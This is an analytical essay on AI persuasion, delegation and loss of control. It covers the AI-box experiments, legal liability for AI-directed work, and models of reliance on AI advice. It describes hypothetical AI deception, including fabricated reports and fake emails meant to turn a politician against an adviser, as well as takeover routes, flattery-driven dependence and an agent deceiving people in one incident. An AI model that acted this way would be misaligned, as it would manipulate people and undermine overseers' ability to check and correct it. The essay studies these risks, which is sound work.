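The boss in the model knows either everything or nothing, and what the boss learns is true. A real head of operations only partly understands a report, and may have got most of that understanding from the advisory system. Even decisions that count as informed may then partly reflect the system's influence. In the model, the boss also knows how closely the subordinate's interests match the boss's own, an assumption that the models of biased advice share.

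The main version of the model also rules out disasters, because the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing. If a recommendation could flood a street, an uninformed boss should sometimes refuse it or demand proof. The model doesn't include anyone below the subordinate either. An engineer still has to carry out an order from the head of operations, and might notice something the head missed.

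The head who signs every order may have to answer for all of them, including the 86% that the system effectively chose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes this position using the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone". People in it lack meaningful control and are there mainly to absorb liability, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly warns against treating a button that lets a human take over as proof that the human has effective control.

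One remedy is to make approving take more effort, for example by requiring the person in charge to write down a reason. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests doing this only for critical or uncertain decisions. People who have to justify every approval soon start approving requests without reading them.

### Jobs that nobody sees whole

People who accept an authority usually carry out a range of its instructions without thinking much about them. Organisation theorists call this range the zone of indifference. Dividing a job into small pieces can keep every piece inside that zone.

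For example, one contractor fits a motor to the valve, another runs a data cable to the chamber, and a clerk adds a new device to the utility's network. Each task is ordinary, and nobody has told the workers anything false, but together the tasks give the advisory software control of the water main.

Criminals have always been able to divide work among people who don't know its purpose. But according to JURIST's 2026 legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, software can write hundreds of small tasks for hundreds of strangers in the time a person needs to write one email. People running large conspiracies have usually had to tell some members the plan, and anyone who knows it can refuse to take part or go to the police. Dividing the work among people who don't know the plan removes that protection. Software that screens requests can also miss the harmful purpose, which may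 become visible only when someone puts the results together.

However, most honest work is also divided into separate tasks. A printer doesn't need to know what a leaflet is for, and companies have good reasons to keep their plans confidential. If workers refused every task whose purpose they couldn't see, they would turn down many harmless jobs. The company running the AI agent, or the platform that carries its orders, is better placed to notice a pattern because it can see more of the tasks. An organiser who used several platforms would make the pattern harder to notice.

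### Experiments on taking tasks from machines

Giving an AI system the power to assign work can improve the results. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) had people and an image-recognition system label 100 pictures of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten labels for each. The system alone got 77.0% right, and people alone got 71.7%. People who could pass pictures to the system got 74.0%, no better than the system alone. When the system passed pictures to people, accuracy rose to 87.0%.

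The system handled a picture itself if its confidence was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise passed it to a person. This worked because different pictures were hard for people and for the system, and the system's confidence was a good guide to its mistakes. People were much worse at judging themselves. On the harder pictures, how often they asked for help was almost unrelated to difficulty. In a second experiment, the researchers automatically passed every picture that a person was not certain about to the system, which raised accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points.

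The researchers calculated the 87.0% after the experiment by combining the system's answers with those of participants, who had labelled all 100 pictures. Nobody took instructions from the system. The result shows that software can be good at deciding who should do what, but it doesn't show how people behave when software is in charge. People who saw only the hardest pictures all day might tire, or lose the skill that made them useful.

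Guggenberger and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in breast cancer screening, where a system from the company Vara handles the scans it is confident about and sends the rest to a radiologist. The combination reduced the radiologist's workload and was more accurate than either the system or the radiologist alone. In both cases everyone agrees on the goal and each answer is right or wrong, which is often not true of a manager's decisions.

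#### Obeying robots and AI managers

Research on whether people obey machines gives mixed results. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues asked people to rename computer files for up to 80 minutes, while either a person or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue if they objected. Of those supervised by the person, 86% continued to the end, compared with 46% of those supervised by the robot. The study was small, but almost half of the robot's group obeyed it even though it had no power over them.

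People deferred more in an apparent emergency. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot's directions out, although half had seen it make mistakes on the way in. This fits Aghion and Tirole's point about urgency, since people have little time to investigate in an emergency.

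Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) found in four experiments that people were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. But this reluctance gives little protection when an unethical job is split into tasks that don't look unethical on their own.

#### Dishonesty at the top of the chain

The user may also behave less honestly when acting through a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people reported die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they made the reports themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. Choosing "profit" let them gain from a false report without making it or asking for it.

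The researchers also had people write instructions for either a human or a language model to carry out. The models were far more likely than the humans to obey outright instructions to cheat, and safeguards reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A human worker can therefore hinder a dishonest user by refusing to cheat. This may not happen when an AI agent relays the work, because the user need never give a dishonest order and the worker may never receive one.

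### Who is guilty of the crime?

English law treats a person who unknowingly carries out a crime as an innocent agent, and the person who caused them to act as the real perpetrator. Krook describes the old case of a man called Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child but did not convict his wife.

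The same principle would protect the contractor who ran the cable without knowing what it was for. But a worker who knows the essential facts can be guilty of helping, even if no court could convict whoever gave the order. Deliberately avoiding the truth may count as knowing it, so a policy of not asking questions is risky.

Under the principle, blame moves up the chain to someone with a guilty mind. An AI agent may be the only participant that had the whole plan, but it isn't a legal person and, in law, has no mind. Krook describes three scenarios in which the blame may fall on nobody. In one, a user asks an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and it starts an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to set up the company and organise its meetings. In another, nobody can identify the user. In the third, several AI agents pass tasks to one another before any reach a human. The table gives Krook's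 view of criminal liability in each scenario and, for comparison, in a case where a user deliberately asks for a crime.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful request, unlawful method | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| Unidentified user | Not liable | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several AI agents | Depends on intent | Not liable | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
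| User asks for a crime | Liable | Not liable | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on knowledge |

Krook also considers a group of users acting together. Across the five scenarios, he counts 20 combinations of party and scenario, and finds no liability in nine of them. In five of those nine, the party is the AI agent itself, so the count makes the gap look larger than it is. A victim may also be able to sue someone who has committed no crime. Negligence requires only that the defendant owed the victim reasonable care, failed to take it and caused foreseeable harm. Developers and users can say that they didn't expect an AI agent to break the law, but Krook notes that this defence weakens as the risks become better known.

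#### Proposals for closing the gap

Krook rejects making AI agents criminally responsible, mainly because there is no good way to punish them. For developers, he draws on an Australian doctrine under which a company's systems and policies can show its state of mind. A court could then find a company reckless for releasing an AI agent with hardly any testing, even if no individual manager intended harm. He would also make developers strictly liable for risks to society as a whole, which means they would be responsible for harm even if they neither intended it nor were careless, as a chemical plant can be when it pollutes a river.

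Krook proposes making it an offence for users to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. He accepts that this could cover researchers who bypass safeguards to find weaknesses, so the offence would need an exception for them. He also proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge.

### Contracts and employment

If an AI agent refuses to pay a worker, the worker needs to know whom to sue. JURIST names the developer, the account owner and the platform as candidates. It overstates the problem when it argues that no contract or labour law was written for a client that isn't a person, because the laws of nearly every American state already allow software to make a binding contract for its owner without human review. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's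 suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The harder, practical problem is that workers on RentAHuman often can't find out who the AI's owner is, so a contract with the owner is of little use to them. The platform could solve much of this by identifying its clients and holding the fee before work begins. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends holding payments this way and writing contracts that compensate workers when a client cancels.

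Employment status affects whether people have a right to the minimum wage and other protections. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers" with a right to the minimum wage, largely because Uber tightly controlled their fares, routes and access to the app. Other courts have ruled differently on similar drivers. According to JURIST, an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026, and France's highest court reversed its position in July 2025 after Uber changed its app.

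JURIST argues that the case for treating a worker as an employee grows stronger as software specifies the work more exactly. This is plausible for someone who takes instructions from the same system every day, but much less so for someone who does a single errand, however detailed the instructions. A European Union directive on platform work similarly presumes employment where the facts show control and direction. It also requires a human to make any decision to dismiss a worker or close their account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

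A company can also avoid the question of who is responsible by employing the staff itself, as Andon Labs did at Luna's shop. The workers then have an employer they can take to court, whatever the AI manager does.

### Should users and workers be strictly liable?

When AI is involved, strict liability helps victims because they don't have to prove what happened inside a model or what somebody intended. It also gives people who would have to pay for any harm a reason to take care or buy insurance.

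Strict liability is a poor fit for workers because it would abolish the protection that the innocent-agent principle gives them. The person who ran the cable could be liable for a flood they couldn't have foreseen by asking reasonable questions. A worker on a $25 job can't investigate the client and often can't afford insurance. Krook recognises another danger when nobody can identify the user. The worker may then be the only person the police can find, which gives the police a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible, and strict liability would make that easy.

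Limiting the rule to risks that are common knowledge helps, but it then looks much like ordinary negligence, which already depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Krook separately discusses a duty on workers to check suspicious requests, such as a request to accept a huge transfer of money. This duty is easier to defend because it requires people to respond only to what they can see.

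The case is stronger for users, who choose the goal, grant the permissions and benefit from the work. Krook compares them with people who keep dangerous animals, who are liable under English law if the animal escapes and hurts someone. The comparison works for a user who removes an AI agent's safeguards and gives it a bank account, but less well for someone who uses a popular product as its maker intended, since that person knows little about how it will behave and can't retrain it. Krook expects the rule would often depend on what the user could have foreseen.

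Another approach is to place more of the liability on whoever had real authority. Aghion and Tirole mention legal scholars who would hold directors and parent companies more liable when they oversee fewer activities, since they then probably had more control over each. Applying this to AI would be fairer to a head of operations who has no time to read the orders they sign. But it would also reward the utility for overloading that person, unless the utility took on the liability that the head escapes.

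## How persuasive could a superintelligent system become?

Nobody can test a superintelligent system, so estimates of how persuasive one could be have to extrapolate from gifted humans and current models. Some people expect it to be little more persuasive than a very good salesperson, while others think it could talk its way past any guard.

### Levels of persuasive ability

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) sorts persuaders into rough tiers. The lowest tier is ordinary people, and the next is typical professionals doing their own jobs, such as a diplomat in a negotiation. The top human tier is the best people in each field, such as Bill Clinton discussing politics face to face or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than the top human tier in several important ways.

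A system can be in different tiers for different tasks. The models that beat elite debaters in short text conversations were arguably above the top human tier at that task, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called the results definitive. But leading a political party is a very different task. In an essay published by Forethought in December 2026, Linch places current models between professionals and the best humans in laboratory settings, but only between ordinary people and professionals in the real world. The second estimate is lower because it also covers long relationships, social engineering and building a movement.

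Linch bases the lower estimate partly on how employers behave. Programmers took up AI very quickly once it could do much of their work. If AI were as good as professionals at selling and marketing, those industries should have done the same, but Linch sees only the level of use that is normal for office jobs. This evidence is indirect, since a firm might hold back for fear of annoying its customers. Linch expects most researchers who run persuasion experiments to rate current models higher than Linch does, and thinks AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best humans at persuasion in the near future.

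The much stronger claim that a superintelligent system could make anyone do anything is doubtful. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself, and he is probably right. Researchers can make image-recognition software mistake one object for another by changing a few pixels, but they usually find the right pixels by examining the software's workings or testing it thousands of times. A system talking to a person can't examine their brain in that detail or reset it after a failed attempt.

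Linch's definition of superhuman persuasion doesn't require anything like this. Clinton couldn't hypnotise voters either, and a system could be far better than Clinton at politics and still fail to persuade most of the people it talked to. Caplan's example is a good answer to the stronger claim but has little bearing on the weaker one.

### The AI-box experiments

The best-known attempt to test what a confined AI could do with words alone is a role-playing game. In 2002, Yudkowsky was arguing with people who said they would simply refuse to release such a system. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat, with the doubter as the gatekeeper who could let it out.

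Under the rules Yudkowsky published, the conversation lasts at least two hours and the gatekeeper has to keep talking. Gatekeepers can refuse for any reason or none, and can drop out of character. The AI player can lie and use tactics that would be unethical in an ordinary argument, but can't offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to choose to let the AI out, so tricking them into typing the words that release it doesn't count. Afterwards the players reveal only the result, unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after his first two games, though he says he followed the AI player's rules in both.

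Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, promising them $10 and $20 respectively if they held out. Both let him out, according to *AI-box experiment*, an online account of the game. His later post *Shut up and do the impossible* describes three more games for money. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped playing.

Later players have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, but writes that gatekeepers should win by default and that AI victories were rare among the many games played. The gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage later disowned the decision to let the AI out. Another person playing the AI prepared a new strategy but still lost, and described the game in *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*.

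*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a game against a housemate. Datawitch had thought losing was impossible but gave in after about four hours. No money was at stake, and the two had not announced the game publicly in advance.

#### What the games can show

These games are weak evidence about machines, because a human played the AI every time. A gatekeeper who resists a human might still give in to a superintelligent system, and the games that the AI player won show only what a human can do. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

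They are also weak evidence about how typical gatekeepers would behave. The players were volunteers with an unusual interest in AI, and they knew that letting the "AI" out would not release a real one. Some may have wanted the AI to win so that people would take its dangers more seriously. Gatekeepers who win easily also have less reason to write about it, as one commenter on Datawitch's post suggested after winning as gatekeeper. Another commenter offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that they would not let the AI out. An AI player who could win more than one game in 11 would profit on average from that bet.

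Publishing the transcripts would settle some of these doubts. Yudkowsky kept his transcripts secret so that readers couldn't see the winning argument and decide it would never have worked on them. The concern is fair, because an AI player might have used a different argument on those readers. But without the transcripts, nobody can check whether a gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would apply only in a game.

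Another commenter compared the game to prison, where inmates talk to guards every day and hardly ever persuade them to open the door. Guards who open it face real punishment, so prisons are probably a better guide than the game to how well humans resist other humans. The games support only the narrower conclusion that some people who can't imagine being persuaded are wrong. An engineer who is certain that no software could talk them into fitting an unsafe valve shouldn't treat that certainty as a safeguard.

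### The case for a low ceiling

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than many suppose. Listening to others is useful only if the listener can avoid being exploited, so people evolved to check claims against what they already believe and consider who is making them. They are especially wary of strangers with something to gain. Mercier thinks this is why most propaganda and advertising have so little effect.

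A more intelligent persuader would still face this wariness. But people need some sign that the adviser has something to gain before they become wary, and most participants in the steering experiments, including physicians, noticed none. Mercier's argument therefore applies better to an AI system that contacts people unexpectedly than to one they already consult.

Another limit is the supply of facts. Current models persuade largely by making many factual claims, and they become less accurate when they make too many. A superintelligent system would know more, but knowing more doesn't create true evidence for a false conclusion. If a water main is in excellent condition, even a superintelligent system would have only a weak honest case for replacing it. It could still lie or select facts that mislead.

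Readers also have limited time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' lead over coached debaters came from the volume of text the models wrote, and that volume can't grow forever. At 240 words a minute, a person needs more than a minute to read a typical 294-word message from one of the models, and a cleverer system can't make them read faster. Great intelligence doesn't make up for every handicap, just as a chess program that could beat any grandmaster would lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces.

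Evolution may also have left less room for improvement in persuasion than in other skills. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum essay that argues the opposite, points out that persuading others has long helped people to survive and have children, while mathematics mostly hasn't. Humans may therefore be close to the limit in persuasion but far from it in mathematics. This makes it reasonable to guess that machines would master mathematics first, but it doesn't establish a limit on how persuasive they could become. Recognising faces has also mattered throughout human history, and software now does it better than most people. Evolution also prepared people to persuade a few dozen acquaintances in person rather than a million strangers in writing.

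The most direct evidence for a low ceiling on persuasiveness comes from comparing models of different sizes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, compared 19 models and found that size mattered less than training and instructions. If that pattern holds, a much larger model might be only slightly more persuasive. But a superintelligent system could differ from current chatbots in more than size, and its developers could also train it to persuade. The experiments also tested short political conversations, in which a few points of opinion change may be the most that any persuader could achieve.

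### The case for a high ceiling

Most of the arguments for a high ceiling are about advantages that a short conversation with a stranger doesn't allow.

One is knowledge of the individual. Tailoring arguments to people's background and views has made them little more persuasive in experiments, as Simon notes. But those experiments relied on a few survey answers, whereas a chatbot that someone has confided in for two years may know about their debts, quarrels and doubts. Datawitch thought that the housemate's personal knowledge was an advantage that an AI with access to private chats would share. A long relationship also lets a system try again. An engineer would have to hold out every working day, rather than for the two hours required of the gatekeeper.

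A system can also speak to many people at once. People decide what to do partly by guessing what others will do, and Linch counts changing those guesses as a form of persuasion. If every general believes that the other generals support a coup, each has a reason to join, and the belief becomes true. The advisory software at a water utility could falsely tell each engineer that all the others had accepted remote valves. The engineers could discover this by talking over lunch, but it would be harder for a thousand people in different cities who never meet.

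A system that controlled a news feed or search engine would have less need to argue, because it could decide which arguments people saw. Tadepalli found almost no sign of AI persuasion in elections or on social media, but deliberately excluded this kind of influence, so that finding is not evidence against it.

#### Learning from millions of conversations

Human persuaders get little reliable feedback. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* cites research by Broockman, Kalla, Caballero and Easton, who found that political professionals were barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade people, and that ordinary people did about as badly. Grow Progress, which promotes message testing to campaigns, concludes that they should test their messages instead of trusting their instincts.

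AI could test ways of persuading people on a scale no person could match. Suppose one way of asking for a donation succeeds 1% of the time and another succeeds 1.1% of the time. By a standard rule of thumb, a reliable comparison takes about 166,000 conversations with each version, or 332,000 in all. A canvasser who has 10,000 conversations in a career would need about 33 careers to detect the difference, while a chatbot with a million conversations a day could detect it in about eight hours and then test another change.

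The professionals' poor predictions can also support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps nobody can predict what persuades people because the effects are small and change with the news. If so, what a system learns from its conversations may be out of date within days. Learning is also slower when the goal takes longer to achieve. A system finds out within minutes whether someone has donated, but may wait years to learn whether it has won their lasting loyalty.

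A system could become more persuasive than any human by combining different people's strengths, even without discovering new techniques. A preacher, a car dealer and a union organiser each succeed with different people. A system that could imitate all three, and tell which one a listener would respond to, would win over more people than any of them could.

#### Persuasion without tricks

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to offer them something that really is in their interest. A superintelligent system could be extremely good at finding such offers. Binder regards this ability as a lower bound on the system's persuasive power, since it could also manipulate people.

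His main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democrats' leader in the US Senate in the 1950s, when the job carried almost no formal power. Johnson found out what each senator wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as things to trade, gaining influence over senators by giving them seats they preferred. He made similar deals over votes, campaign money and local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but accepted his deals because the terms were good.

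The number of possible deals grows much faster than the number of people. The Senate had 96 members for most of that decade, which makes 4,560 possible pairs. A million people make about 500 billion pairs, and many useful trades involve more than two people. No human could search them all, but a system with accurate information about what each person wanted might find many trades that people had missed.

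This is the best argument for a high ceiling, because it doesn't assume that people are gullible. Mercier's wary listener can examine a good offer and still accept it. But the system needs access to many people and a reputation for keeping its promises, and an honest deal can't get people to do something that would leave them worse off by their own standards. Binder adds that rival systems could make competing offers, reducing what each one gained, though the best system might use its early gains to pull further ahead.

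### Choosing whom to approach

A persuader that can choose its targets may not need extraordinary skill. If an approach succeeds with probability p, and a system makes n independent approaches, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Even a system with limited persuasive ability could get someone to carry out a task if it approached enough people. If each approach has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 5,000 approaches give a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and about five successes on average. A system that was twice as persuasive would need about half as many approaches to have the same chance, but software can often reach more people far more easily than it can become more persuasive.

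*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* applies this idea to politics, arguing that an AI system seeking power could support many ambitious people at once and then concentrate on those who made progress. A friend of the author had argued that people in a society notice strange events, adapt and push back, whereas a computer works normally until the moment someone breaks into it. In reply, the essay cites Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon as proof that human-level persuasion and political skill can be enough to take over a country.

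The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look because they include only people who succeeded, while thousands of others with similar ambitions failed. The essay acknowledges this but argues that a system supporting many candidates could succeed even if most of them failed. That depends on whether the failures would affect the other attempts.

#### When the calculation fails

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but people warn each other. Suppose each failed approach has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the campaign. If an approach works on one person in a thousand, the system has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before an alarm, however many people it could have contacted.

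Skill matters again in this version, since a system ten times as persuasive would raise its chance of success to about 50%. A system that was no more persuasive would reach the same chance if each failure were a tenth as likely to set off an alarm. It could do this by making requests so ordinary that nobody would think of reporting a refusal, such as asking an engineer whether they had considered a remote valve.

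The attempts can also all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new company rule makes everyone refuse, and that otherwise the approach works on one person in 500. On average it still works on one person in a thousand, but 5,000 approaches now have only a 50% chance of producing a success, because half the time everyone would refuse, however many people were approached.

Often there aren't 5,000 suitable people, either. If only the utility's forty engineers can fit the valve, a success rate of one in a thousand gives the system about a 4% chance of persuading at least one of them. The chance is also much smaller if people have to agree in pairs. If the 5,000 people formed 2,500 pairs and each person decided independently, the system would have about a 0.25% chance of persuading both members of at least one pair. Yudkowsky suggested a similar change to his game, so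 that the AI player would have to persuade a committee of gatekeepers.

### Observations that would separate the views

Models and debaters tied when both wrote equally briefly and slowly, and the two sides make different predictions about how future models would do under the same limits. If future models still tie, that would support the view that their advantage comes mainly from volume. If they win clearly, they must be getting better at choosing what to say, and the best humans can't be close to the limit of persuasiveness.

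Even a clear win would reveal little about how persuasive a model could become over a long relationship. Researchers could test this by having the same model advise two randomly chosen groups for several months, with its memory of past conversations switched on for only one group. Afterwards, the model could ask everyone to do something that takes effort, such as spending a Saturday volunteering. If the group whose conversations the model remembered complied much more often, that would favour a high ceiling on persuasion, because the model's ability would be the same in both groups.

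Outside the laboratory, rapid adoption of AI by fundraisers, sales teams and recruiters would be an early sign, because they lose money if a method doesn't work. For the argument about selection, the most useful figure would be how often people who refuse a suspicious request report it. If that rate were low enough, a system could succeed with arguments no better than those of today's systems.

There may not be much time to watch for these signs. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence, which would give people some warning. Linch wrote most of the December essay before evidence appeared in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research, and now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before that research is fully automated. If full automation comes first, models could improve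 so quickly that a test showing ordinary human ability at persuasion would be out of date before it was published.

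## Could influence over people lead to loss of control over AI?

An AI system could persuade a city to buy hundreds of useless valves without people losing control of the AI, as long as staff could still find the mistake, switch off the software and run the pipes without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a similar standard for humanity as a whole. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic way of regaining it. Depending on AI, or temporarily handing it decisions, isn't enough. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the debate about loss of control is divided, and the philosopher Sven Nyholm has questioned whether control is always good and losing it always bad.

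Influence over people could lead to a lasting loss of control in three ways. A system could recruit helpers or become an adviser that leaders can't safely ignore, or people could follow AI advice out of habit until they could no longer judge it. Each scenario requires several things to be true at once.

### Recruiting helpers

In this story, a system uses people to get what it lacks, as in Yudkowsky's sketch of the hired laboratory worker. Five conditions have to hold:

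1. The system pursues an aim that nobody gave it.
2. It can reach people and give them some reason to help.
3. Enough of them do help, whether or not they know what they are helping with.
4. Their help leaves the system with something lasting, such as money or equipment.
5. By the time anyone objects, nobody can take those things away.

There is good evidence that AI systems can reach people and that some people will help them. AI agents have hired staff, and thousands of users campaigned for GPT-4o without being paid. The evidence that AI systems have aims of their own is weaker. Even the agent that deceived people in the AISI incident was trying to complete an exercise that AISI had set.

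The last two conditions are mostly conjecture. Luna's shop is the closest example of an AI system with lasting assets, but Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff. AISI shut its agents down soon after noticing what they were doing. No AI system in these cases used people's help to keep something its operator wanted back.

### The adviser nobody can afford to ignore

A system could also gain power by being useful to people who already have it. The 2026 forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a persuasive AI would be harder to resist than a salesperson. A leader with a very capable AI adviser will have good reason to believe it, because it has usually been right, and will seldom have a particular reason to doubt one claim more than the rest.

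In the essay's main example, an AI wants to convince a politician that a long-time human adviser is secretly working against them. The AI is behind several sources that seem to agree. The chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often absent. In a think-tank report fabricated by AI, the adviser's foreign policy suggestions turned out badly. Angry emails arrive from constituents, some of them fake. When the politician asks for the opposing case, the AI gives the weakest arguments it can find. The politician also remembers ignoring the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, which later cost the state $40 million in emergency repairs.

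The essay argues only that such a system could persuade most people of something "slightly crazy", not that it could persuade them that 1 + 1 = 3. It deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the system is trying hard to deceive and may be colluding with other AI systems.

The lie can work only if the politician relies on AI, has more reason to trust it than to check it, and hears no convincing correction from anyone else. Governments are adopting AI. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. The experiments with physicians and data specialists suggest that qualified people often follow an adviser without noticing that it is steering them.

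The essay adds that leaders who distrust their AI will be slower than rivals who trust theirs, and will lose to them. This is a strong argument against checking everything, but a much weaker one against checking a few decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as dismissing a close adviser.

The weakest claim is that corrections would fail. The essay cites tobacco executives, who long maintained that smoking was safe, but they had money at stake, and most of the public eventually accepted the evidence. The accused adviser could also bring the politician a diary and witnesses, a better defence than an engineer has against a forecast based on millions of pressure readings. A rival AI system could expose the lie too, though according to the essay it might not always be willing or able to.

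Even if the lie succeeded, the politician would still be in charge. Dismissing the human adviser would matter because it would remove a source of information that the AI didn't control. A leader would lose control only after many such decisions, once nobody was left who could check the system's claims. Whether a system could bring that about is conjecture.

### Following advice by default

People could also lose control without any system planning it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an AI assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later can't find the way without it. This happens even though nobody has lied and the driver still wants to go to the same places.

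Oberman's model tracks ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round of advice to the next:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades, and η is how strongly a message builds it, for example through flattery. In Oberman's numerical example, reliance doesn't fade, and the adviser gets more approval the more the person relies on it. A message that builds reliance immediately lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1. It also raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round, though each round counts 5% less than the one before. These later gains add up to about 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session, so they outweigh the initial loss only in the longer one.

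On these figures, with no limit on the number of rounds, the adviser does best by building reliance until the person follows it about 47% of the time, which takes 64 messages. If each round counts only 1% less than the last, it does best by continuing until the person follows it about 90% of the time. Training on approval could produce this behaviour in a system that has no plan.

In the example, the adviser always recommends the easier of two actions and the person values only the harder one, so all reliance is harmful. Real advice often helps, and the general model counts that help in the adviser's favor. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan. It also leaves out the loss of skill, which would make matters worse, because a driver who gave up the assistant after a year would be worse at finding the way than before.

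#### Evidence from conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send them, then came straight back for the next one. Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

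In 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500, the researchers found evidence that a user had acted against their own values. Some users, for example, regretted sending a message the chatbot had written. The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret taking advice don't always tell the chatbot. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle could have such effects, compared with under 1% of those about software.

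Users gave these riskier conversations better ratings than average, so a developer that trains on ratings has an incentive to produce more of them. These conversations also became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the increase may only reflect a change in who was sending feedback.

The study shows that some people hand over personal decisions, which is much less serious than a whole society being unable to judge its advisers. It also doesn't count every lost skill as a loss of power. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars, but they are no worse off if they have a satellite receiver. Judging advice is different because people need that skill to notice when advice is wrong. They tend to test an assistant on questions they can answer and then trust it on the ones they can't. If they also get their news from it and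 ask it whether AI is trustworthy, they may never find out that it is wrong.

#### From individuals to institutions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how whole societies could lose influence in small steps, which they call gradual disempowerment. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over the work, the institutions need people less and can drift away from what people want. Drift in one institution speeds up drift in others, for example when companies use their wealth to change the law. Eventually people can't influence the outcome and may not be able to support themselves.

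AI is already replacing some human work, but the later steps are conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues compare the situation to that of states that live on income from natural resources such as oil, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and so have less reason to listen to them. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions can therefore outlast the dependence on taxpayers that helped to create them. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to teach, police and run its oil industry, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state hardly needed its people.

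### Does a gain for AI have to be a loss for people?

All of this could still leave people better off if AI systems used their growing influence well. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, is about power-to, so it doesn't follow that people must lose what the systems gain. At the utility, a system that can close a valve in seconds has gained power-to while making the city's water supply safer.

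People could still lose in three ways. AI systems could have illegitimate power over them, deprive them of the means to build a good life, or take away their say in how civilisation develops. Bales thinks the last two losses are more plausible if a system has broad goals, meaning goals that cover long periods and that more resources would always help to achieve. For example, a system whose goal is to keep making more money might try to take everything, while one that only has to advise on a single trade in the next minute would gain little from controlling a country.

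The case for systems seizing power over people also depends on what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where a system is strong enough to control people and still has a motive to do so. A very strong system may have no reason to control people, because it wouldn't benefit from their labour and they couldn't threaten it. A system might also pass through this zone quickly, or trading with people might take fewer resources and be safer than forcing them.

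Trade doesn't settle whether people would keep control, because a system can manipulate its trading partners, as Bales acknowledges. A very powerful system could also harm people without controlling them, by taking resources they need. Bales considers the arguments for extreme outcomes speculative and the question unsettled, which seems right. The case for a total loss of control is fairly strong if systems are far more capable than people and have goals without limits, and much weaker if either assumption is false.

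### Refusal as a brake

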